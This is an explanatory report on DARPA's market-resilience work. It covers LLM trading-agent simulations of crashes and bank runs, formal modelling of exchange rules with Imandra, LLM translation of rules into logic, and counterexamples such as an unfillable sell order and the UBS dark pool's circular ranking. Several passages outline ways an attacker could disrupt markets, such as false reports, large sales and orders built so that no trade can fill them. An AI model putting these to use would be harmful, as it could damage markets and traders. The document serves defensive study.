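Researchers gave each of three LLMs a holding of 300 shares and asked it to buy, sell, or hold in 108 market situations, repeating each situation three times. Half of the situations included an invented, unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company. Two models sold every time the report appeared, and the third sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

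Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100 a share. Hundreds of agents made the choices the LLMs had made, while other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. With 400 agents, the false report led to a crash in every run, and the price fell by about 9.6 percent on average. A price band like the one on US exchanges did not pause trading in any of 300 runs, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the band moved down with the price.

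A false report is outside IMR's scope, but another of their experiments is closer to DARPA's concern. A sale of about $12 million over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6 percent when no AI agents were trading. With 300 agents based on a DeepSeek model, the price fell at least 5 percent after the same sale in 94 percent of runs. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made no difference, because that model did not trade on price changes alone. The damage from a sale depended on which software the other traders used, which isn't recorded in an exchange's rulebook.

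The simulated market was thin, and all the agents made decisions every four minutes. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own interval, between one and ten minutes, the false report caused a crash in only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, but still caused one in 97 percent of runs with 600 agents.

Safeguards inside the trading software worked better than the exchange's price band. One froze an agent's new orders after a sharp price fall, without consulting the LLM, and another stopped an agent from trading after a 3 percent loss. Together they kept the fall after the false report to about 1 percent. A more familiar precaution, automatically selling an agent's shares at a 3 percent loss, backfired. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs because each wave of sales set off the next.

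AI agents have also wrecked simulated markets that have no order book. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five AI-run companies sell the same product for 365 simulated days. When each customer compared three companies, 87 percent of the companies run by Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 67 percent of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, mostly after undercutting one another until they were selling below cost. None of the companies run by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt.

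In a second market, one swindler secretly ran several of the twelve sellers of used cars. With three false sellers, the swindler took less than 5 percent of revenue, and with nine, 10 to 17 percent. The AI buyers avoided most of the bad offers, but they also bought less, and the number of bids per round fell from about ten to six. That drop might satisfy the kind of attacker DARPA is concerned about, even though a swindler would regret the lost sales. Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

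*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes simulated financial failures that happened without an attacker. In one simulation, 15 AI depositors decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. The bank could survive if they left it in, but it failed in 77 percent of runs. In a similar test, eight lenders chose whether to renew a loan, and the borrower defaulted in 83 percent of runs. When depositors could form groups whose members promised not to withdraw, the bank failed in 26 percent of runs.

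Fu and colleagues chose settings in which both survival and failure were possible, and every agent in a run used the same LLM, so these figures are not estimates for real banks. Still, the results suggest that an attacker may only need to start a panic, which the participants would then continue themselves.

Other evidence suggests that AI traders are less prone to herding than people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites an experiment by Hansen and Lee, who gave LLMs a herding test that researchers had first run with finance professionals. The LLMs relied on their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. This is consistent with Wang and Saxena's results, because their agents did not need to copy each other to sell together. They read the same report and reacted to it in the same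 way.

*Agentic Trading*, a 2026 survey of research on LLM traders, calls flash crashes caused by fast AI agents "mechanistically plausible", and the simulations don't support a stronger claim. A real exchange has a far greater variety of traders than the simulations, including people who can stop and think. Its officials can also undo the damage, as exchanges did after the flash crash by canceling the trades furthest from normal prices.

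### Earlier Pentagon work on economic attack

DARPA's interest in hostile trading goes back about a decade. By 2017, the agency had spent a year and a half consulting high-speed traders, hedge funds and exchanges for its Financial Markets Vulnerabilities Project, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Slashdot. At informal meetings, participants thought up ways to bring down US markets and ranked them by how feasible they seemed. Officials called the project an early-stage pilot. Its list was limited to what participants could think of, and IMR's automated search is meant to find weaknesses beyond those.

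Wade Shen, the DARPA program manager quoted in the 2017 report, also made an impression on Dewhurst. In the DARPA interview, Dewhurst recalled a DARPA event at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that he attended in his early twenties, when he was analyzing market data for the research organization MITRE. Shen walked in wearing shorts and a wrinkled shirt, and a room full of people in suits went quiet to listen. Dewhurst did not name the project, but the speaker and setting are consistent with DARPA's work on market weaknesses.

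He now also runs National Security Economic Theory (NASCENT), which DARPA announced in January 2026. It concerns economic statecraft, the use of tools such as sanctions to reach foreign policy goals. According to DARPA's *NASCENT* page, the program will combine economics experiments with formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving things about a system) and mechanism design (the study of how to write rules so that self-interested people produce a desired result).

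*National Security Economic Theory (NASCENT)* (Dewhurst, 2026), presented at a briefing in February, compared two attempts at economic pressure. In 1956, an American threat against the pound ended the Suez crisis, in which Britain, France and Israel had invaded Egypt. In 2026, US oil and financial sanctions were not meaningfully affecting Russia's war in Ukraine. Dewhurst suggested that the world economy may have become too complex for the old tools, that governments may lack precise ones, or both.

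NASCENT's teams are to develop theory that officials could use to create new markets or other arrangements that serve US security. According to DARPA's *NASCENT Q&A*, participants in war games will receive the theory before they learn the scenario, so that nobody can tailor the theory to the test. Dewhurst has said that the program "might just fail" and that he may not know for more than a decade whether it succeeded.

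IMR has a narrower task than NASCENT because it looks for flaws in markets that already exist. When a prospective applicant asked whether other countries could use NASCENT's published theory against the United States, DARPA replied that they would not use it effectively, if at all, because it conflicts with their ideologies. DARPA's confidence is surprising, since IMR assumes that adversaries can study US markets well enough to break them.

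### Has any state done this?

There seems to be no public case of a government disrupting an exchange or an auction through ordinary orders. The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* comes closest to alleging one. It describes unusual trading that several Western institutions detected in March 2025 and attributes it to manipulated data. It says the details are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether there was an attack, or whether a state was involved.

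The think tank's better-documented examples are of theft and extortion. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and ransomware groups linked to the Kremlin have extorted hundreds of millions of dollars from Western companies. These cases show considerable skill, but the governments and their allies were using finance to get money. A regime that steals to pay for its weapons is unlikely to accept losses on trades meant to disrupt a stock exchange.

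Two other episodes are closer to DARPA's scenario. Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, wrote in his memoir *On the Brink* (2010) that he had learned of a Russian proposal to China that summer. The two countries would sell large amounts of bonds issued by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to force Washington to rescue them. According to Paulson, China declined. Russia denied the story. If it is true, at least one government has considered using ordinary bond sales to coerce another.

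The other episode involved an actual shortage. In 2021, the Russian state company Gazprom delivered the gas it owed European customers under long-term contracts but sold little more, even though prices were soaring. Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, accused Russia of holding gas back. Gazprom said it had met its obligations. A supplier that large can raise prices without exploiting a flaw in an exchange's rules, and Russia has no comparable power over the markets for American electricity or shares.

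Skeptics have other arguments besides the lack of cases. Pushing a share's price below its value attracts buyers, which is one reason prices recovered so quickly in 2010. An attacker also has to leave cash or shares with brokers, where the US government may be able to freeze them. China, the rival with the most money to spend, owns hundreds of billions of dollars in US government bonds and would itself suffer from a panic. A state that wants chaos can also use hackers, which doesn't require collateral.

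The argument about bargains is much weaker for electricity. A fall in a share price may do little lasting harm if it reverses by the end of the afternoon, but hospitals and military bases cannot wait for a cheaper hour to use power. Even in the stock market, a government might accept a large loss to cause a short disruption during a military crisis.

The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a successful one could look like an ordinary bad day. US regulators took almost five months to publish their main report on the flash crash, and its explanation did not include spoofing. But the same reasoning could support a belief in any number of secret attacks. A crash that nobody can trace is also useless as a threat, because the victim does not know whose demands to meet.

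## Turning market rules into a formal model

Software needs a formal model of a market before it can search that market for weaknesses. DARPA wants LLMs to help write the model from the market's filings and specifications. People wrote the model by hand in the Nasdaq study, so using LLMs for this step is still largely untried.

### What goes in and what comes out

US stock exchanges file rules with the SEC that explain, in legal prose, which orders they accept and who trades first. They also write technical specifications for programmers at trading firms, with details such as the largest quantity that fits in one message. A modeler needs both, because a weakness may depend on a limit that appears only in the specifications.

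The formal model defines the kinds of orders that participants may send. It also defines the market's state, which is all the information the market must store between actions, such as the waiting orders. For each permitted action, the model specifies exactly how the state changes and any trades that result.

The model has to be a program that people can run, so that they can feed it real orders and compare its trades with the market's. But test runs can cover only a tiny share of the possible sequences of orders. If an order can have any of 1,000 prices and 1,000 quantities, there are a million possible orders, and the number of possible sequences of ten orders is a 1 followed by 60 zeros. To cover all of them, people also have to be able to prove statements about the model, treating prices and quantities as unknowns, as in algebra.

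Some languages serve both purposes, including the modeling language of Imandra, a reasoning system based on the programming language OCaml. Every program in it is also a mathematical definition, so nobody has to check that a program and a separate set of formulas agree. But the modeler has to follow strict rules. Lin, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Imandra CodeLogician* that no part of a model may change the state directly. Instead, it has to take the current state as an input and return the new one.

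An LLM could also read the documents and look for weaknesses without a formal model. Lin and colleagues asked LLMs detailed questions about how programs behave, including in unusual cases. LLMs that could use a formal model and a reasoning engine were 41 to 47 percentage points more accurate than LLMs alone. The researchers work for Imandra's maker, which sells the engine.

### A small invented market

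This market trades a single share and has four rules:

1. A seller posts an order with a price, a quantity, and a minimum trade size. The order waits until buyers have taken all of it.
2. A buyer sends an order with a quantity of at most 1,000 shares and the highest price the buyer will pay.
3. The market tries the waiting sellers from the lowest price up, and the earliest first at the same price. A trade happens only if it is at least as large as that seller's minimum. Otherwise the market moves on to the next seller.
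4. The market cancels any part of a buy order that cannot trade at once.

The state is the list of waiting sell orders, sorted by price and then by time. Each entry consists of three positive whole numbers: the price in cents, the number of shares left, and the minimum. The state contains no buy orders because they never wait. Participants can change it in two ways:

| Action | What the participant chooses | How the state changes |
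|---|---|---|
| Post a sell order | Price, quantity, minimum | The order joins the list, behind every order with the same or a lower price. |
| Send a buy order | Highest price, quantity from 1 to 1,000 | Each trade reduces the shares left in a sell order. An order with no shares left drops off the list. |

The size of a trade depends on how many shares the buyer still wants, how many the seller has left, and the seller's minimum. In OCaml, the rule takes three lines:

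```
let trade_size wanted left minimum =
  let size = min wanted left in
  if size >= minimum then size else 0
```

The second line picks the smaller of the two quantities. The third line allows the trade if that quantity meets the minimum and otherwise sets the trade's size to zero.

Suppose three sellers are waiting:

| Seller | Price | Shares left | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $10.00 | 300 | 100 |
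| Bo | $10.01 | 800 | 500 |
| Chen | $10.02 | 600 | 100 |

A buyer wants 700 shares at no more than $10.02. Ana sells all 300 of hers, and the buyer still wants 400. Bo won't sell fewer than 500, so the market skips him, and Chen sells the 400 at a slightly higher price than Ana's. The new state contains only Bo's order, still for 800 shares with a minimum of 500, and Chen's, now for 200 shares with the same minimum of 100.

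### The UBS dark pool

A real venue has many more rules. The Swiss bank UBS runs a US dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display its waiting orders, and describes it to the SEC in a filing called Form ATS. In *Case Study*, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015) translated the June 2015 filing into a formal model of about 800 lines. Their work won a UBS competition with 620 entrants. They also founded the company, then called Aesthetic Integration, that makes Imandra. The company has a commercial interest in this kind of modeling, and its *Automated reasoning for government, intelligence, and defense* advertises work with DARPA on the resilience of national markets.

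Ignatovich and Passmore wrote the model themselves. They estimated that someone who knew the venue could do it in two weeks at most. In a letter to the SEC that November, Aesthetic Integration (2015) said its own work had taken less than a week and estimated that modeling a full exchange would take up to a month.

One passage of the filing concerns the best bid and the best offer across all US exchanges. Normally the bid is lower. If the two are equal, the market is "locked", and if the bid is higher, it is "crossed". UBS would match orders in a locked market but not in a crossed one. With simpler names than in the original, the definition is:

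```
if best_offer = best_bid then LOCKED
else if best_offer < best_bid then CROSSED
else NORMAL
```

Clients could also ask UBS not to trade their pegged orders in a locked market. The model represents this request as a yes-or-no field in each order, and another definition blocks the trade if the field is yes, the order is pegged, and the market is LOCKED.

Writing definitions like these forces the modeler to fill gaps. The filing lists five order types, and Imandra won't accept the model until it can price all five.

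Other gaps require a guess. UBS let clients set a minimum quantity, and the pool would trade only if a single order on the other side had at least that many shares available. Suppose a client wants to buy 1,000 shares with a minimum of 300, and 800 have already traded. The rule alone does not settle whether the last 200 may trade. In the version of the model that Imandra published online, they may, because the effective minimum is the smaller of the client's minimum and the shares left. This is a sensible reading, but UBS's computers might have worked differently.

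### Where a translation goes wrong

Ignatovich and Passmore called the filing ambiguous and acknowledged that they had not consulted UBS. According to a comment in their code, they inferred the meaning of one setting from the filing's examples. Garg and Sarswat (2022) write in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* that exchange rules in general tend to be vague and that nobody has proved them consistent with each other. Aesthetic Integration told the SEC that English prose was the wrong format for these disclosures and that venues should submit formal models instead.

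Some rules depend on judgments that no document explains. UBS sorted orders into four categories, including one for clients whose orders it considered unlikely to be followed by a price reversal. The model contains the categories but not the method UBS used to assign them, so each order arrives already labeled. Lin and colleagues recommend using a placeholder for an unknown step like this. A proof then has to hold whatever the step does, unless the modeler adds an explicit assumption about it. If that assumption is false, the proof may not apply to the real market.

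People also leave out facts that seem too obvious to write down. When Imandra searched the online model for a flaw in how the pool ranks orders, it returned an example in which the best offer was a negative price and a client who had ordered 3 shares still had 8,367 left to trade. Nothing in the model ruled out either one. An LLM that reads a rulebook has to supply many such facts, or the search will turn up cases that could never happen.

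A filing can also leave out important rules. The SEC accused UBS of offering two order types between 2008 and 2012 that it had not disclosed to all clients or to regulators. They let some clients use prices in fractions of a cent to get ahead of others. UBS had also used a feature missing from its documents to keep certain clients' orders from trading with each other. It paid $14 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Even a perfect translation of UBS's filings from those years would have omitted the fractional-cent pricing and the limits on which orders could trade with each other.

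Formal models also often omit links between markets. The UBS model takes the best bid and offer from the exchanges as inputs, as if trading in the dark pool could not affect them. This is reasonable for studying how one venue ranks orders, but it would not be enough for a case like the California crisis, in which the price of gas helped set the price of electricity. Capital reports that DARPA wants the models to cover interactions between markets, but each added market brings its own documents and ambiguities.

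The hardest mistakes to notice are those that leave a model consistent but wrong. The published UBS model seems to contain one. UBS let clients switch on an option to trade with "conditional indications", which are tentative orders the sender hasn't yet confirmed. In Imandra's code, switching the option on blocks some of these trades, and leaving it off allows them. A reasoning engine would not reject the reversed rule, because a market could work that way. Imandra's finding about how the pool ranks orders does not depend on this option, but the reversal shows that even specialists writing a model by hand could get a simple sentence backward.

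### How accurately LLMs translate rules

There seem to be no published measurements of how well LLMs translate an exchange's rulebook into a formal model. The closest evidence comes from *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), which used 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. These rules resemble market rules in their conditions and exceptions.

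They had an LLM translate each rule into logic, then back into English, and then into logic again. A solver, software that can determine whether two formulas ever give different answers, compared the two logical versions. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the versions agreed for 45 to 67 percent of the rules. An LLM then looked for the step that had gone wrong and redid it, up to three times per rule. This raised agreement to between 79 and 95 percent, and agreement was highest for GPT-5.2 when Claude located its mistakes.

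One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's first translations without knowing which had passed the agreement test. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful to the law and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that failed, 8 were also faithful and 3 had minor errors. In this small sample, the test failed many faithful translations, so Claude's first attempts were better than the low agreement suggests.

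The opposite error is more worrying for IMR. If an LLM omits the sellers' minimums when it translates the invented market, the English version of its model will not mention them, and neither will the second translation. The two translations will therefore match, and the test will not catch the mistake.

Every attempt at repair failed for twenty-six rules, many of which had exceptions, nested conditions, or a numerical limit that depended on something else. These features are common in market rules. For example, the width of a US price band depends on the share. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes other typical errors, such as a formula that covers only the common case or goes further than the original sentence.

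Amrollahi and colleagues also made the task easier than translating a rulebook would be. They translated each rule separately, although laws often refer to one another. They gave the LLMs a fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 terms, which a person had drafted and an LLM had extended under supervision. Each new market would need a similar vocabulary, prepared by a person or by an LLM that could do it reliably.

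An LLM can also check another LLM's translation. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal version, drawn from textbook programs and mathematics competitions. Some of the pairs were faulty. In one, the English requirement was to remove the first item of a list, but the formal version was to remove the last. A proof can't reveal such an error, because a program can satisfy the wrong requirement. All 182 faulty versions of the textbook programs passed formal verification.

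Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 to 84 percent at checking translations when it saw the original requirement and the formal version together. The score is the average of the share of correct translations it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught. Amster and colleagues then had a smaller model describe the formal version in English without seeing the requirement. When Claude Sonnet compared this description with the requirement, it scored 88 to 93 percent. The extra step probably helps because a model that has just read "remove the first item" tends to interpret the code as doing that too. The benefit was smaller for stronger models and disappeared for the strongest one tested.

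Newer LLMs probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in these studies. But a model of a market combines many rules, and small error rates add up. If an LLM has a 99 percent chance of translating each rule correctly, and its errors are independent, it has only a 13 percent chance of getting all 200 rules right in a 200-rule model. Not every error would matter, but a search for weaknesses may well find errors in the model before it finds a real flaw in the market.

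### Checking the model against the market

The most direct way to check the model is to replay real orders through it and compare its trades with the actual trades. Aesthetic Integration proposed in 2015 that trading venues do this every day and report any difference to the SEC.

Garg and Sarswat built such a checker for a basic order book. They used the proof software Coq to prove that their matching program follows price-time priority, never leaves two orders waiting that could trade with each other, and does not lose, invent, or alter orders. They also proved that any two programs with these three properties produce essentially the same trades from the same orders. If an exchange's trades differ from the checker's, the exchange must have violated at least one of the properties.

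They ran the checker on real exchange data. *Double Auctions* (2024) describes a similar check for auctions that collect orders first and match them all at once. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The program in Garg and Sarswat's *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024) processes ten million orders in a couple of minutes, while their earlier one took days. But the new program handles far fewer order types than a large US exchange offers.

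For IMR, a difference between the model and the exchange's behavior could mean that the model is wrong or that the exchange does not follow its own rules. The second has happened at the New York Stock Exchange, which the SEC penalized after its Arca market failed to execute certain trades as its rules required.

Replay can test a model only against what traders have already done, while IMR is looking for combinations that nobody has tried. Suppose everyone in the invented market had always traded in multiples of 100 shares, and no seller had set a minimum above 100. A model that left out minimums would still reproduce every past trade. The records needed for replay can also be hard to get, because dark pools keep orders confidential and exchanges' public data feeds leave out hidden orders.

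Generated tests can cover situations missing from the records. Imandra can divide all possible inputs into groups within which the model behaves the same way, then create a test for each group. Lin and colleagues give the example of a shop whose discount depends on whether a customer is a premium member and whether the order exceeds 100, which produces four groups and four tests. Passmore (2024), in *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*, recommends running such tests on a trading venue's real system and then continuing to audit its trades.

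The software derives these tests from the model, so they can miss rules the model leaves out. If the model omits the market's minimum trade size, nothing in it would lead the software to create a separate test for trades below that minimum. The venue also has to cooperate, since an outsider can't safely try strange orders on a live market.

That leaves review by people who know the market. They may not need to read code, because an LLM can translate the model back into English for them to compare with the rules. A UBS employee could probably have spotted the reversed option quickly. Staff can also explain practices that no document describes, if their employer is willing to disclose them.

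## Proving that a market is safe, or finding a counterexample

DARPA wants markets to become "fundamentally more resilient to attack". A computer cannot check a formal model against that phrase, because it does not define an attack or specify how much damage a market can suffer and still count as resilient. A 2026 solicitation from the same DARPA office describes resilient software as able to "withstand and recover in the face of challenging conditions", which is no more exact.

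Somebody has to turn the aim of market resilience into conjectures, which are precise statements about the model that should hold if the market is resilient. The automated reasoning engine then tries to prove each conjecture or find a counterexample, which is a specific sequence of permitted actions that makes the conjecture false.

### From an aim to a conjecture

Each of these conjectures expresses part of a broader aim:

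| Aim | Conjecture |
|---|---|
| Waiting orders are real offers | For every waiting order, there are permitted orders that would fill it. |
| Priority is consistent | If order A ranks ahead of B, and B ranks ahead of C, then A ranks ahead of C. |
| Clients get equal treatment | Changing only the identity of the clients does not change the price of a trade. |
| Disruption is expensive | A participant who loses at most $1 million cannot move the price by more than 5 percent in five minutes. |

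The Vanguard USA reports that DARPA's Nasdaq study used a conjecture much like the one about waiting orders. Consistent priority matters because more complex trading software relies on the matching rules. In *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets*, Sarswat and Singh (2020) warn that "all bets are off" for that software if traders can exploit a flaw in the rules to jump the queue.

The conjecture about losses is the closest to DARPA's concern and the hardest to write. "Loss" needs a definition, because a trader who sells shares receives cash for them. One could value each share at its price before the attack. The imaginary exchange with the simple circuit breaker fails easily by that measure, since selling 11 shares there costs $21 and lowers the price by 11 percent.

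The conjecture must also specify what other traders can do. If the model lets them do anything, the engine can find a counterexample in which all other buyers cancel their orders and the attacker then sells one share for a cent. If the model keeps their orders in place, a proof does not cover a panic like the one in May 2010, when buyers withdrew. An analyst could choose something in between, such as a limit on how many buyers cancel, but that limit would be an estimate of how people behave rather than one of the market's rules.

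Even a conjecture that looks obvious can be wrong. Passmore (2017), in *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects*, describes an analysis of the SIX Swiss Exchange, whose rules covered five order types and 22 types of product. He wanted to prove that a client's identity does not affect prices. His conjecture was that if the best buy and sell orders in two situations were the same except for the clients who sent them, the next trade would take place at the same price in both.

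Imandra, the reasoning system used for the UBS model, found a counterexample in which the best orders on both sides were market orders. According to Aesthetic Integration's *Transparent Order Priority and Pricing* (2015), the exchange then had to hold an auction, and the auction price also depended on the other waiting orders, which differed between the two situations. The exchange had not favored anyone, so the analysts corrected the conjecture by requiring the other orders to match too, and Imandra proved the corrected version.

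### How an engine covers every case

A reasoning engine leaves the inputs unknown, whereas a tester chooses them and looks at the results. In the invented market, for example, the size of a trade is the smaller of what the buyer still wants and what the seller has left, or zero if that amount is below the seller's minimum. A simple conjecture is that no trade is ever smaller than the seller's minimum.

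The engine assumes the opposite and looks for numbers that fit. It needs a trade of at least one share that is also below the minimum, and the rule allows only two cases:

- The smaller number meets the minimum, and the trade has that size. The size would then have to be at least the minimum and also below it, which is impossible.
- The smaller number does not meet the minimum, and the size is zero. But the engine needs a trade of at least one share.

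Neither case produces a counterexample, so the conjecture holds for all quantities. If sellers' quantities and minimums could go up to a million shares, checking the conjecture by testing would take about a quadrillion tests.

According to *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* by Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues (2020), Imandra gives questions like this to Z3, a solver that combines logic with arithmetic. Such a solver picks which yes-or-no conditions to treat as true, such as "the trade meets the minimum", and checks whether any numbers satisfy all of them. If none do, it records which conditions clashed and avoids that combination from then on, which can rule out an enormous number of cases.

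Rules that repeat are harder to check. A buy order in the invented market may have to pass one waiting seller or a thousand, and the number isn't known in advance. Imandra first searches for a counterexample that needs no repetition. If it finds none, it works through one more step and searches again. It stops when it finds a counterexample, can show that further steps make no difference, or reaches its step limit.

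Passmore and colleagues almost always start this way, because early models and conjectures tend to contain mistakes that short counterexamples expose quickly. But a search limited to 25 steps would miss an attack that takes 26.

### Sequences of any length

Mathematical induction removes the limit. For example, one conjecture might be that every order waiting in the invented market has at least one share left. The list of orders is empty when the market opens, so the conjecture holds at the start. The engine then has to show that if the conjecture holds before any action, it still holds afterward.

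Participants can take only two actions. A seller can post an order, which must have a positive number of shares. A buyer can send an order, which cannot take more shares than a seller has left. A sell order with no shares left drops off the list. Neither action can break the conjecture, so it holds after one action, then after two, and so on for a sequence of any length.

Induction can also fail on a true conjecture. Suppose the conjecture is that the order at the top of the list always has the lowest price. After a trade removes that order, the next one moves up. The induction assumes only that the old top order had the lowest price. It doesn't follow that the new one has the lowest price of those left, so the proof fails. The proof succeeds with the stronger conjecture that the whole list is always in order of price.

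Imandra tries some strengthening of this kind automatically, and users can supply more. Finding the right stronger statement takes experience, so this may be one of the tasks where an LLM would help most. The engine would check each suggestion, so a bad one would waste time but could not produce a false proof.

### Testing and simulation

Exchanges already test their software extensively. *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) notes that testing cannot guarantee that this software meets regulators' guidelines. Aesthetic Integration complained that financial regulators required "sufficient testing" without defining it, while aviation regulators gave precise requirements.

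Tests still have an advantage over proofs about a model, because they run the exchange's actual software, including any mistakes the programmers made when they turned the rules into code.

A simulation also runs particular cases, but it adds traders who react to events. Wang and Saxena's simulations could estimate how often a large sale led to a crash when AI agents were trading. A reasoning engine can show that a crash is possible under the rules, even if this would take orders so strange that no simulated trader would send them, but it would not normally estimate how often crashes happen.

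A one-in-a-billion combination of orders may not deserve much attention from an ordinary risk manager, but an attacker can choose that combination on purpose, so its frequency in normal trading is a poor measure of the danger. This is the best argument for using a reasoning engine in IMR. Simulation is better suited to working out how other traders would respond once the attacker had sent the orders.

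### An order that nobody can fill

The invented market has a weakness that is easy to miss when reading its four rules. The conjecture is that permitted buy orders can eventually fill every sell order.

The engine treats the seller's quantity and minimum as unknowns. Buyers may ask for at most 1,000 shares at a time. If a buy order for 1,000 shares is too small to trade with a seller, every smaller buy order is too. The engine therefore looks for a sell order whose minimum is greater than 1,000 or greater than its own quantity.

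The search might first return a sell order for one share with a minimum of two. The four rules allow this order, but a real market would probably reject it as an obvious mistake. The analyst adds the condition that the minimum cannot exceed the quantity and runs the search again.

Now the engine returns a sell order for 2,000 shares with a minimum of 1,500. The largest possible trade is 1,000 shares, so no trade can meet the minimum. Two buyers cannot combine their orders to reach it, because the market checks each trade against the minimum separately. The order can wait forever, so the conjecture is false.

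Each rule is reasonable by itself, but using both creates the weakness. A cap on buy orders limits the damage from a typing error, and a minimum spares a seller from many tiny trades.

If the market displays its waiting orders, an attacker could post this one at $5 while the share is worth $10. Other traders would see 2,000 shares on sale at half price but could not buy any. Sarao had to keep moving his fake orders so that they would not trade, but this attacker could leave the order in place at no cost because the rules prevent it from trading.

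The counterexample does not show how much harm the order would do. Experienced traders might notice the minimum and ignore the price, but software that copies the lowest displayed price, or pegged orders on another exchange, could react badly. To estimate the harm, the analyst would have to add those traders or that exchange to the model.

### The UBS ranking

The best-documented counterexample for a real trading venue involves the UBS dark pool. It dates from the same year as the SEC's case against UBS but is a separate problem.

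In January 2015, the SEC announced a settlement with UBS and called the $12 million penalty its largest against an alternative trading system (SEC, 2015). UBS had offered one of its undisclosed order types, PrimaryPegPlus, almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders. According to the SEC order quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *UBS's Dark Pool Was Shady* (2015), the dark pool accepted hundreds of millions of orders at illegal fractional-cent prices between May 2008 and March 2011.

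The undisclosed feature that shielded some orders from those same firms was available only for orders placed through UBS's own trading algorithms. UBS took about 30 months to tell all its clients about the feature.

Ignatovich and Passmore set out to express the SEC's complaints as conjectures about the rules UBS filed that June. One conjecture was that the pool never keeps an order with an illegal fractional price. Another was that if two situations matched in every trading restriction listed in the filing, the best orders would trade in both or in neither. A secret shield would make this second conjecture false, but only in a model that included the shield.

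They found the ranking problem by accident while writing the model. Within two seconds, Imandra reported that the pool's rule for sorting orders was not transitive, meaning order A could rank ahead of B, and B ahead of C, without A ranking ahead of C.

The filing had different ranking rules for firm orders and for the tentative ones called conditional indications. Firm orders ranked by price and then by time. Conditional indications ranked by price, then by quantity, and only then by time. If a firm order and a conditional indication had the same price and time, the firm order went first. Imandra produced three orders that exposed the conflict:

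| Order | Type | Effective price | Time | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm | 10.0 | 237 | Not relevant |
| B | Conditional | 10.0 | 237 | Larger than C |
| C | Conditional | 10.0 | 236 | Smaller than B |

Order A ranks ahead of order B because they arrived together and A is firm. B ranks ahead of C because B is larger. But C ranks ahead of A because C arrived earlier. This ranking is circular, so the three orders cannot be sorted correctly.

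A computer that sorts them anyway will produce a list, but the result can depend on an irrelevant detail, such as the sequence in which the program adds the orders. Suppose it starts with C and adds the other two one at a time, placing each at the bottom and moving it up as long as it outranks the order directly above it. If the program adds A before B, the list is C, A, B. If it adds B first, the list is B, C, A. The owner of B is last in one case and first in the other, although A and B arrived at the same time.

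This meant traders could not work out from the published rules who would trade first. Ignatovich and Passmore argue that past trades would hardly have revealed the problem either, because there are so many trades and the conflict arises only in certain combinations.

The filing does contain the flaw, but Ignatovich and Passmore knew nothing about UBS's software. It may have settled such conflicts in some consistent way or kept conditional indications in a separate list, in which case the filing would have misdescribed the pool. Their study also does not show that anyone lost money or could have used the circle to disrupt trading. It is stronger evidence that an engine can find mistakes specialists overlooked than that it can find attacks.

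Another of their counterexamples was less troubling. They conjectured that, of two otherwise similar orders, the one with the better price would trade first. This was not always true, because clients could choose a setting that stopped some of their own pegged orders from trading. The filing described the setting, so the counterexample mainly showed that they had not accounted for it in their conjecture.

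Finding a realistic counterexample can take several attempts. After the engine returned the negative share price mentioned earlier, Imandra added conditions that ruled out such values and searched again. The new example had positive prices, but one of its three orders had no shares left to trade. The ranking flaw also arises without this oddity, such as when B is for 500 shares and C for 200. Still, somebody has to check each example before concluding that it describes a real weakness.

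### The limits of proof

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A market model with an unlimited order book and sufficiently complicated rules can simulate any program, so determining whether such a market will ever reach a certain state can be as hard as Turing's problem.

This means that no engine can settle every conjecture about every model, though a particular exchange may still be possible to analyze. A search may therefore end without a proof or a counterexample, and DARPA's targets allow for some unsettled conjectures even in the program's last phase. A failed search is not evidence that the market is safe, although someone who wants a clean result might treat it that way.

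An analyst can avoid Turing's problem by limiting the model to, say, 20 waiting orders and ten actions. A computer could then answer the question given enough time, but the search may still take too long. If each of 20 sellers may or may not trade with a buy order, there are up to about a million combinations. With a second buy order and all 20 sellers still waiting, there are about a trillion. Solvers can often rule out most of these without checking each one, and better methods may let them handle larger models. But search time is hard to predict, and each new order type can increase it.

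Leaving out detail makes analysis faster. Lin and colleagues describe how users can limit one of Imandra's analyses to situations that interest them, or have it treat a complicated calculation as a single unit instead of examining each case inside it. But nobody knows beforehand which details matter. An analyst who simplified the invented market by removing minimum trade sizes would get answers sooner but miss the weakness.

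*Formal verification of trading in financial markets* contains computer-checked proofs about two important kinds of auction. The proofs are correct, but they rely on the simplifying assumption that every order is for a single unit, so they cannot cover an order for 2,000 shares with a minimum of 1,500.

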